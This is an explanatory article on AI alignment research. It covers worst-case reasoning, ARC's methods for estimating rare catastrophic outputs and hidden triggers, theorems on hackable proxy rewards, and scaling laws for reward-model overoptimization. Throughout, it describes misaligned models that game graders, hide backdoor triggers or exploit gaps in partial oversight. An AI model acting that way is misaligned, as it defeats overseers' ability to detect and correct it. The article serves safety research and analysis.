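Without such optimization, Garrabrant accepts weaker evidence. The number 82,000 is written with only 0s and 1s in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. No proof rules out a larger number that is written this way in bases 2 through 6, but a simple probability argument makes one very unlikely, and a search of numbers up to 2,000 digits long found none. Garrabrant would rather bet the world that no such number exists than accept a 1% risk of destroying it.

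In both examples of amplification, Garrabrant assumes a search that compares every option and keeps the most extreme one. Gradual training can fail to find a rare flaw, as it did in the run that Lyu and colleagues began from a natural starting point.

### Different reasons to assume the worst

Alignment researchers have several reasons for planning around bad cases, and they do not always distinguish between these reasons. If someone objects that a scenario is far-fetched, the right reply depends on why researchers are considering it.

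| Reason | Example | Reply to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|---|
| Something is selecting for failure | A misaligned AI system looks for a harmful plan that ten human reviewers will miss | Rarity is no protection unless the search cannot reach the plan |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | Most models that training could produce have the wrong goals | It is the likely result, and the argument should be about how likely |
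| A general solution is more useful | A cryptographer assumes that someone reads every message | Perhaps, but a method that works here will also work in easier cases |
| Effort has more effect in harder cases | A researcher who thinks disaster unlikely prepares for a harder problem than they expect | It is, but extra work makes more difference there |
| Many unlikely failures add up | A terrorist gets a job labelling training data | It is, but there are many others like it |

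If a hundred independent failures each have a 0.5% probability, there is a 39% chance that at least one will occur. The argument about effort can favor working on either harder or easier problems. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as research progresses, a little extra progress raises that chance about 25 times as much when it is 50% as when it is 99% or 1%. An optimist should therefore prepare for a harder problem than they expect, and a pessimist should work on an easier one.

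The most important distinction for AI is between a misaligned system and the process that trains it. A misaligned system may look for any gap in its overseers' defences, so closing half the gaps may achieve little. Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights (the numbers inside it) to improve its score, not to make it harm people. If a dangerous model is possible but training almost never produces it, it will probably never exist. How often training produces dangerous models therefore matters more than whether one is possible.

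Testing can raise the share of dangerous models among those that developers keep. Suppose 1,000 training runs produce 10 dangerous models that hide their goals and pass every test, 100 safe models that also pass, and 890 models with obvious faults. Only 1% of the models are dangerous, but about 9% of those that pass are. The developers have selected for dangerous models by discarding the obvious failures, even though they didn't intend to and gradient descent wasn't optimizing for such models.

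Ordinary users can also drive a system into unusual cases. People who want as much as possible of something often push software to its limits, much as the simplex method ends at a corner of the feasible region. Programmers can therefore plan for such cases without assuming that their customers are hostile.

Assuming the worst about everything can make a machine-learning problem impossible. Suppose a program has learned from a million labelled images, and an opponent may choose the label of every new image after seeing the program's prediction. The program will always be wrong about the new images, whatever method it used to learn. The worst case therefore gives no way to choose between learning methods, just as it gave no way to choose between cache policies. Researchers can instead assume the worst about only one part of the problem, or aim for low regret compared with the best fixed rule.

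### Training does not fight back

Critics of the security argument emphasize that training differs from an attacker. A filter that blocks 99% of new attacks may soon block almost none, because attackers learn to avoid it. But a training method that gives a model good values 99% of the time does not get worse with use, because gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat the developer. Finished models do face attacks from some users, who search for "jailbreaks", or prompts that get past a model's restrictions.

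The critics also think that computer security is a poor guide to machine learning. Changing the order of the steps in a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it, but swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model often does little damage. Engineers can also combine skills by adding together the weight changes from separate rounds of training, and larger models tend to be more robust. But most of this evidence concerns performance on ordinary inputs. A network can tolerate random damage and still fail on a carefully chosen input, much as a hash table can work well until an attacker picks the keys.

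A further objection is that good values don't require perfect robustness. Almost anyone might act badly after enough pain, hunger or exhaustion, but people try to avoid being tortured or starved. An AI system that wanted to keep its values could similarly avoid inputs that might corrupt them.

Defenders of the security argument accept that gradient descent has no hostile intentions, but it searches for a model that scores well on the training data, and a misaligned model might also score well. Developers therefore need to ask how their plan could fail before they choose the data and the scoring rule. Both sides agree that a misaligned system could become an adversary but disagree about how often training would produce such a system. A success rate of 99% would be excellent for most products but inadequate for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

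### Agents that try to fool their evaluator

Another objection accepts that strong search finds errors in an evaluator. It concludes that developers should avoid building agents that look for them.

Suppose a mother wants her son to work hard at school. She could bring him up to value hard work, or to value doing whatever she would rate as hard work. At first he would behave the same either way. But if he values her rating, he has a reason to study her biases as he gets cleverer. If she is attracted to the gym teacher, he might get better ratings by spending time near the gym. If he became far more intelligent than his mother, he might find an argument that persuaded her to give him top marks whatever he did, whereas a son who valued hard work would have no reason to look for one.

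The more plans an agent considers, the more it selects for errors in its ratings. Suppose all plans are equally good, and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The top-rated of 10 plans is then overrated by about 1.5 on average, and the top-rated of a million by about 4.9. A person who compares a few options loses little this way, but an agent that can invent plans to mislead the evaluator might lose far more.

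This objection concerns how a trained agent chooses its plans, so developers can still use a grader in training. They might reward a model for correct code and get one whose goal is to write correct code. An agent whose only goal was high marks would work against the grader meant to check it. Some trained models do act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards, so developers cannot assume that training will produce an agent whose goal is the correct code itself.

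MIRI similarly advises never running a search that would hurt people if it succeeded. Yudkowsky thinks avoiding such searches accounts for most of the difficulty of alignment, while some critics think a different design could avoid them fairly easily.

### Useful, secure and rarely wrong

Some researchers hope that ordinary engineering will solve the alignment problem, because companies want products that do what their users ask. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (Pace, 2019) replies that AI differs from other engineering because a misaligned AI system might look for its own weak points and hide them from inspectors, which a badly built bridge doesn't do.

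Pace uses a prison analogy to explain why partial oversight may not be enough. Suppose prisoners do useful work in several offices, and the guards start watching one office. The guards can now reward good work there and punish bad work. But prisoners who planned to dig a tunnel from that office can dig it from the next one. Similarly, better tools for understanding an AI system could make it more useful while still leaving parts of it where harmful behavior could go undetected.

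In the discussion of the essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that developers can try to avoid creating a powerful adversary. For example, they might align a system slightly more capable than people, then use it to help align the next. They might also detect hostile goals before they become dangerous. The detector would need to be extremely reliable, but nothing powerful would be working against it unless it had already failed. Shah concluded that developers need "very low rates of failure" in settings without an adversary. He added that he would be much less optimistic if AI progress were sudden.

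A reply in the same discussion pointed out that MIRI also wants to avoid "facing a transhuman adversary in the first place". On this view, the danger comes from powerful search that reaches strange and extreme options, and an adversary is one likely result of mishandling that search. MIRI wants a plan that would still work if an AI system's abilities grew suddenly. Shah agreed that such a plan would be better, but thought it would probably take much more time and effort than one that assumes gradual progress.

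### Estimating very small probabilities

If safety depends on a very low failure rate, developers need a way to measure it. A billion tests without a failure cannot distinguish a rate of 1 in 10 billion from zero. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has been looking for a way to estimate such rates.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* sets out the problem. Let M be a model, D a distribution of inputs, and C a check that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate

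Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

when the probability is too small for ordinary sampling to find a single case. This is still typical-case analysis, because it depends on D. But if D is broad and the estimate is low enough, the result begins to resemble a worst-case guarantee.

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could give it newspaper articles with false dates, but an intelligent model might notice other details that didn't fit. With a good estimator of low probabilities, testers could randomize details they cannot predict, such as the name of the president, instead of having to produce one convincing set of articles. If a few of the combinations would convince the model, testers could estimate the chance of bad behaviour over all of them and train the model to reduce it. They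 would still need to think of a distribution that included the trigger.

Importance sampling is one way to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in a million, and researchers change the sampling so that every form of it becomes 100,000 times more likely. About 100 of 1,000 samples will then show the event. Counting each of these as 1/100,000 of a case gives about 0.001 cases per 1,000 samples, or 1 in a million. If the new sampling misses some of the ways the event can happen, the estimate will usually be too low.

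ARC compared several methods of estimating the probability that a small language model, with one, two or four layers, would choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. The researchers used eight input distributions and tested 256 tokens for each, with probabilities from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Each method had enough computing power for about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would almost never have produced the token in question.

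Two forms of importance sampling were the most accurate. A third method used activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. It split the final activations from each run into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This produced about 4 billion samples from 65,000 runs. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than the simplest alternatives.

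ARC still thinks looking inside the model will be necessary, because importance sampling has to find examples of the event. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input for which SHA-256, a standard hash function, gives a chosen 256-bit output. But anyone can estimate the chance of that output as 2^−256 by treating the function's outputs as random. A model could in principle hide a trigger just as well, and a search for examples would then find nothing.

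Later work has made importance sampling much more efficient. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of a harmful answer to a given query by altering a model's activations to make harmful answers more common. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues instead change the weights of a copy of the model, training it to produce the rare event more often while limiting changes that would make the estimates unstable. Unlike ARC's first experiments, both methods keep the input fixed and study the randomness in the model's output.

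Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In one group of tests, for probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average, which is precise enough to distinguish a 1-in-a-billion risk from a 1-in-a-million risk. However, the researchers had reference probabilities for checking these estimates, and no model was trying to conceal the events.

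ARC has meanwhile turned to simpler networks. *ARC progress update* (2025) describes a new focus on methods that reveal more about a network's outputs than random sampling does. ARC conjectures that whenever sampling can estimate a quantity, reasoning from the system's structure can do at least as well, if someone points out the relevant structure. If so, researchers could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

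In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for simple networks with random weights. Their method starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs, adds more detailed statistics where necessary, and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network. In a rare-event test, it used about as much computation as running 5,700 samples. Its typical error was under 30% even for events with probabilities of around 1 in 570,000, which 5,700 samples would usually miss. It outperformed the alternatives for probabilities down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

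The method works less well on deeper networks. With eight hidden layers instead of four, its most detailed version did worse than sampling at the widths tested. Trained networks are a bigger problem because training gives the weights a structure that the method doesn't account for. Wu and colleagues think a solution will probably need a record of how training changed the weights.

ARC now plans to build an estimator that is robust to adversaries and use it during training to find and remove deceptive behaviour. For trained language models, the most accurate estimates so far come from importance sampling, which can still miss a well-hidden trigger.

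## Proxy rewards: what the impossibility theorems prove

The security argument assumes that an AI system's objective will differ in some places from what its designers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that this is almost unavoidable, if "differ" means that the two rewards rank some pair of behaviours in opposite orders. Their theorem has much the same role in reward design as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has in voting, and is just as easy to overinterpret.

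### Hackable and unhackable pairs

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write J(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns. A true reward and a proxy reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′).

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable. A tie under one reward doesn't count as a reversal.

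For example, suppose a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot always cleans a definite set of rooms, because a higher score never means fewer clean rooms. But the robot can get the maximum score without cleaning the kitchen, so an unhackable proxy need not lead to the best behaviour.

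A hackable proxy can also lead to the best behaviour. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 0 | 0 |
| Always the second action | 1 | 1.5 |
| Third action 55% of the time, first action 45% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the third action | 2 | 2 |

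The mixture has a higher true reward than the second action but a lower proxy reward, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. The same reversal occurs for any mixture of the first and third actions that uses the third between 50% and 75% of the time. Yet an agent that maximizes the proxy always takes the third action, which also has the highest true reward.

### Why almost every pair is hackable

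The theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers any set of policies that contains an open set. This means that the set includes some policy together with every policy close enough to it, so that all the probabilities can vary a little independently. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if at least one of them gives every policy the same score. (The paper's abstract mentions only a constant reward, but the theorem allows both exceptions.)

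The proof uses visit counts. Let F(s, a) be the average number of times a policy takes action a in situation s, with later visits counting for less. The policy's expected reward is then a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a).

The rewards R are the weights, so J is linear in the visit counts. In the three-action example, the visit counts are the probabilities of the three actions, and the possible policies fill a triangle with one action at each corner. All policies with a given true reward lie on a straight line across the triangle, and all policies with a given proxy reward lie on another. If the two lines cross, some policy near the crossing has a higher true reward but a lower proxy reward than the policy at the crossing, so the two policies form a reversal.

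Only parallel lines avoid this. The two rewards then rank the policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders, and opposite orders are hackable. Because J is linear, the lines have the same slope everywhere, so two rewards that agree throughout a tiny region agree on all policies. In problems with many situations, the lines become flat surfaces in a higher-dimensional space, but the argument is the same.

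Training should soon discard bad policies, but Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies to the good ones, because the near-optimal policies also contain an open set. In the example, taking the third action 96% of the time and the first 4% has a true reward of 1.92 and a proxy reward of 1.92. Taking the third 90% of the time and the second 10% has a true reward of 1.90 and a proxy reward of 1.95. The proxy reverses the order of the two policies, but choosing the one it favors loses only 0.02 in true reward.

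### When the policies are limited

Skalse and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result. For any finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does nor scores them all equally. They find one by gradually changing the true reward into its negative. Along the way, at least two policies must swap places in the ranking, and they tie just before they swap. The proxy at the first tie gives equal scores to some policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it does not reverse the order of any.

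If the agent in the example must always take the same action, rewards of 0, 2 and 2 are such a proxy. An agent that maximizes it may choose the second action, which is worth half as much as the third. The hackable proxy of 0, 1.5 and 2 would have been better.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the result for finite sets also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. Suppose there are two actions and three policies, which take the first action 0%, 50% and 100% of the time. Any reward must favour the first action, favour the second, or treat them equally. A proxy therefore gives the same ranking as the true reward, the opposite ranking, or a three-way tie, and it cannot tie just two of the policies. The condition is easy to meet, and the correction doesn't affect the impossibility theorem.

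Strictly, neither theorem covers a language model. Training can adjust a model's probabilities almost continuously, so its set of possible policies is effectively infinite. But the model has far fewer adjustable weights than there are possible texts, so it cannot vary every probability independently. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite policy sets that contain no open set, only some of which allow unhackable pairs. A reversal needs only two policies, however, so most proxies for a language model are probably hackable too.

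### Planning with a learned model

Some AI systems plan with a learned model of their environment, which predicts the results of each action. Even with the correct reward, errors in these predictions can make a worse policy look better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a learned model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. The paper proves that, on any set of policies containing an open set, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or all the policies have the same value in the model or in reality.

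The earlier proof does not apply here because a policy's value is not linear in the model's predictions. The new proof uses small changes to a policy. If the change that helps most in reality points in a different direction from the change that helps most in the model, some other small change will help in one and hurt in the other. If the two directions agree everywhere, the rankings agree too. The proof also covers rewards, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues is a special case. The encouraging result for finite sets does not hold here. In one counterexample with three policies, every possible model gives the same ranking, so no model can merge policies without reversing them.

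The paper also asks how large the reversals can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the model's predicted probabilities are wrong by at most δ. A reversal larger than ε means that reality favours one policy by more than ε while the model favours the other by more than ε. No such reversal exists if the planning horizon, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter, is at most

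½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With an error of 1% and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A horizon of 100 steps would require an error of about 0.01%. This is still a worst-case guarantee, but engineers can extend the horizon by reducing the error, whereas under the simple definition, nearly every model counts as exploitable.

### What the definition leaves out

The definition of a hackable pair does not account for how much true reward a reversal loses, how common reversals are, or whether an optimizer will ever move from the better policy to the worse one. The table compares three proxies for the actions with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The shares are for pairs of policies drawn uniformly at random from the triangle.

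| Proxy rewards | Share of pairs in the wrong order | Largest true loss in a reversal | True reward after maximizing the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1.001, 2 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 0, 1.5, 2 | 1 in 12 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 in 3 | 2 | 0 |

All three proxies are hackable, but only the last would worry a designer.

The size of a proxy's error doesn't reliably predict the damage either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that reward a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but a long wait follows, so an agent can reach it only once every 100 steps, for an average of 1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 for every step spent just short of the goal, the agent gets more proxy reward by staying there forever, and its true reward is zero.

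Whether an optimizer encounters a reversal depends on its path. Suppose it starts by taking the three actions equally often and then weights each action by e^(k × proxy reward), where k rises as it optimizes harder. With proxy rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2, the true reward rises from 1 to 1.50 at k = 1 and 1.92 at k = 5. Although reversals exist elsewhere, the true reward never falls along this path because the proxy ranks the three actions correctly.

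Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 30,400 cases in small artificial environments, using proxies that ranged from nearly correct to unrelated. In 19.3% of cases, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimization of the proxy increased. Nearly all these proxies must have been hackable, so knowing that a proxy was hackable would not have identified the cases in which true reward fell. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated the proxies, and may be quite different for the graders that companies use.

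Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, partly because it counts good behaviour that an optimizer would never find. A robot that learns to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, so it matters little that the proxy gives no reward for doing so. They add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), under which a proxy is hackable only if maximizing it gives a lower true reward than a reference policy. The proxy of 0, 1.5 and 2 is not hackable under this definition, whatever the reference policy is.

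### How far the parallel with voting goes

The theorem on proxy rewards and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem have a similar logical form, because each shows that a requirement about all cases fails in at least one, apart from a few exceptions such as constant rewards or dictatorships. An unhackable proxy must never rank two policies in the opposite order from the true reward, and a strategy-proof voting rule must never let a voter gain by lying, whatever the profile of preferences.

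The parallel fails in several ways:

- A manipulable profile includes a voter with a reason to lie. A hackable pair includes two policies but nobody who starts at the better one and has a reason to move to the worse one.
- A voter's gain need not harm the designer, but a reversal always involves a loss of true reward, though perhaps a tiny one.
- The voting theorem already holds for a finite number of profiles and rules that don't use chance. The theorem on rewards depends on policies that can vary continuously, and it fails for most finite sets.
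- A voting rule acts on reports that people can falsify, while a proxy reward scores behaviour.

The voting theorem applies literally to AI training in one place, the collection of human feedback. Companies often ask people to compare a model's responses and then train the model on their answers. These people may have different preferences, and any of them might exaggerate to pull the model toward their own. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with k such people, any strategy-proof training method has a worst-case loss of at least (k − 1)/k. This problem comes from the people who supply the feedback, so it would exist even if the model never exploited the resulting reward.

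### A proxy that omits something

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies where an optimizer ends up when its proxy leaves out some of what people care about, a question the theorem on hackable pairs doesn't address. In the paper's model, the state of the world consists of several attributes, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum. A robot changes the state to maximize a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

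Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. True utility is the sum of four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

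| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, extra revenue or engagement adds twice as much true utility per unit of resources as extra diversity or well-being. Optimizing the proxy therefore raises true utility until all four attributes reach 5. After that, the losses exceed the gains, and true utility ends below where it started.

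Their main theorem gives conditions under which true utility falls below any level one cares to name:

- For every level u, the set of affordable states with true utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction makes the state either unaffordable or worse than u.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

If each attribute contributes separately to utility and cost, it is usually enough that each becomes steadily less valuable relative to its cost as it increases.

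Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who can watch the robot and switch it off. If the person assumes only that the robot will raise its proxy, the maxmin choice is to switch it off at once, because it might raise revenue slightly while destroying any amount of diversity. They find this result unsatisfying, so they assume instead that the robot doesn't waste resources and reduces diversity only to gain revenue or engagement. In effect, they replace an adversary with a self-interested optimizer. The person can then choose a proxy that is sure to raise true utility for a while, by including the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. By updating the proxy often enough, the person can keep raising true utility until the attributes are about equally valuable at the margin.

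### When the omission does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the main theorem doesn't identify the right conditions. In the paper's example, true utility is the sum of two attributes, x and y, and the proxy is x alone. Neither attribute can be negative, and resource limits require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximizing x gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. True utility therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world starts at x = y = 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it starts at x = y = 2.

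Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to predict harm by itself. The theorem guarantees harm only if the minimum of y is low enough, and here the minimum is zero, which is not low enough. Neth also thinks compactness is too strong, because it excludes any utility function that has a lowest possible value. If we compressed the utilities in the example into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states, maximizing x would do the same kind of damage, but the compactness condition would fail.

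Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every truly best state has some omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then does not reach a truly best state, though it may still improve on the starting point. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Both conditions hold when the example starts at x = y = 3, but only Minimal Balance holds when it starts at x = y = 2.

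Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already shown that the omitted attributes end at their minimum. But it turns an abstract condition into a question that a designer can try to answer: would people prefer today's world to any world in which an omitted attribute is at its minimum? The answer is probably yes for community well-being and probably no for the number of fonts on a website.

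Neth also doubts that updating the proxy solves the problem. To know which attributes matter most at each moment, a person would need to measure all of them, and people use proxies because they can't measure everything. A simpler strategy is to stop when true utility starts to fall, but this too requires a way to notice the fall. All these results describe the final state, so they don't show how soon the damage would begin.

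### A proxy with a single error

Proxies can also fail without omitting anything. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a finite number of states, each with a true value between 0 and 1. Developers test a proxy by checking that it gives the wrong value for at most a share β of the states. A proxy is catastrophic if maximizing it hard enough always drives the true value to its minimum. If no state has a true value of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows at least one error.

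In one example, an AI system controls two railway switches. The true value is 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. A proxy that is right about the first three outcomes but gives the crash a value of 1 is wrong about only one state in four, yet it ranks the crash highest. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and one such error could still be enough to cause a catastrophe. Perfect states make the test easier to satisfy safely, because a catastrophic proxy must then underrate all of them as well as overrate a terrible one.

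Unlike the reversals in the three-action example, this error is at the top of the proxy's ranking, so a strong enough optimizer will find it. But the theorem shows only that such a proxy could pass the test, and most single errors would be harmless. If the proxy gave the crash a value of 0.8, the system would still send both trains straight. If the value were a random number between 0 and 1, it would exceed 0.9 only 10% of the time. But with 50 such disasters, each given an independent random value, the chance that at least one would rank first is over 99%.

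## Reward models under growing optimization

Whether a flawed proxy does harm depends partly on how strongly it is optimized. Researchers have studied this closely in reward models, which learn to assign scores from human judgments.

To train one, a company shows people pairs of responses to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. It then trains a language model to give each response a single number, so that the numbers predict people's choices. Under the usual formula, a response with score s₁ beats one with score s₂ with probability

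1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)).

The model predicts that a response scoring one point higher than another will win 73% of the time, and one scoring two points higher will win 88% of the time. Once trained, the model can score responses that nobody has judged.

Developers commonly optimize against a reward model's scores by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, or by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

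Both methods move the language model's behaviour away from where it started. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives response y the probability π₀(y) and the optimized one gives it π(y), then

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

For best-of-n, this is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 for 10 responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

### Where true quality turned down

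Most later work builds on an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

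The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For example, if the curve peaked at 400 responses, by the formula it would return to its starting level at over a billion responses. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

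Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both improved gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned little. Adding a KL divergence penalty during reinforcement learning had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

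The decline was clear only on average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one of the small reward models chose "A sponge" from 10 responses. It chose an answer about a tornado from 100 responses, which the gold model scored below average, and a pothole from 30,000, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

The gold model was only a stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

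### Later results, with and without a decline

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

But true reward does not always decline as optimization increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible patterns: true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. A proxy that adds five points to every response's true reward, for instance, still ranks the responses correctly, so choosing by it never does harm.

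In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether accuracy declines as reward models choose among more candidate answers. They used four reward models to choose among up to 256 candidates for each mathematics problem, and a program could check the answers. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, no decline was statistically clear. When they saw only the answer, one model's accuracy on the harder problem set peaked at 4 candidates and was about 6 percentage points lower at 256. This drop largely disappeared when the researchers hid the question but kept the usual layout, so the unfamiliar format probably caused it.

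They also examined public data on 65 combinations of task and reward model, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and code. Failures among the top-scoring answers were rare, and all were in code generation. However, the data contain only 32 answers per question. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until n, the number of answers per question, approaches 1/δ, so 32 answers would usually miss a flaw in the top 0.1%.

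Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the original design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the quality of each response is an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ. No method can then improve average quality by more than

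σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, further optimization cannot raise the limit without more data.

In their experiments, the best gold score rose roughly in line with √(log M) as M increased from 600 to 300,000. This growth is slow, since 500 times as much data raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in proportion to log(pM). For best-of-n, this means roughly that a company with twice the data can choose from twice as many responses.

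Changing the selection method can also prevent a decline in performance. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that performance with ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while a version that treats unfamiliar responses pessimistically kept improving. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes another version that stays closer to the original model and does not get worse as n grows.

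### Why rare, large errors matter

Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true quality of a response with proxy score u is

u · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the variances are equal, true quality is half the proxy score on average. The proxy overstates quality, but expected quality still rises with the score, however high the score is.

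The result is very different if huge errors are more common. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x as x grows. The last column of this table replaces the normal error with one drawn from Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution.

| Proxy score | Expected true quality, normal error | Expected true quality, heavy-tailed error |
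|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |

With the heavy-tailed error, about 1 response in 7,000 scores above 20, nearly always because of a huge error rather than high quality. With the normal error, a score that high would practically never occur.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, raising the required proxy score eventually removes the whole gain in expected quality. "Catastrophic" here means only that expected quality ends up no better than at the start.

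They also showed that a KL penalty may not help. Suppose a model gives a response with an enormous proxy score once in a billion times. Training could raise this to once in a thousand with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If the score is a million points, the average proxy score rises by about 1,000. If the distribution of proxy scores has a heavy enough tail, training can therefore raise the average by any amount with almost no KL divergence, without making the model any more useful.

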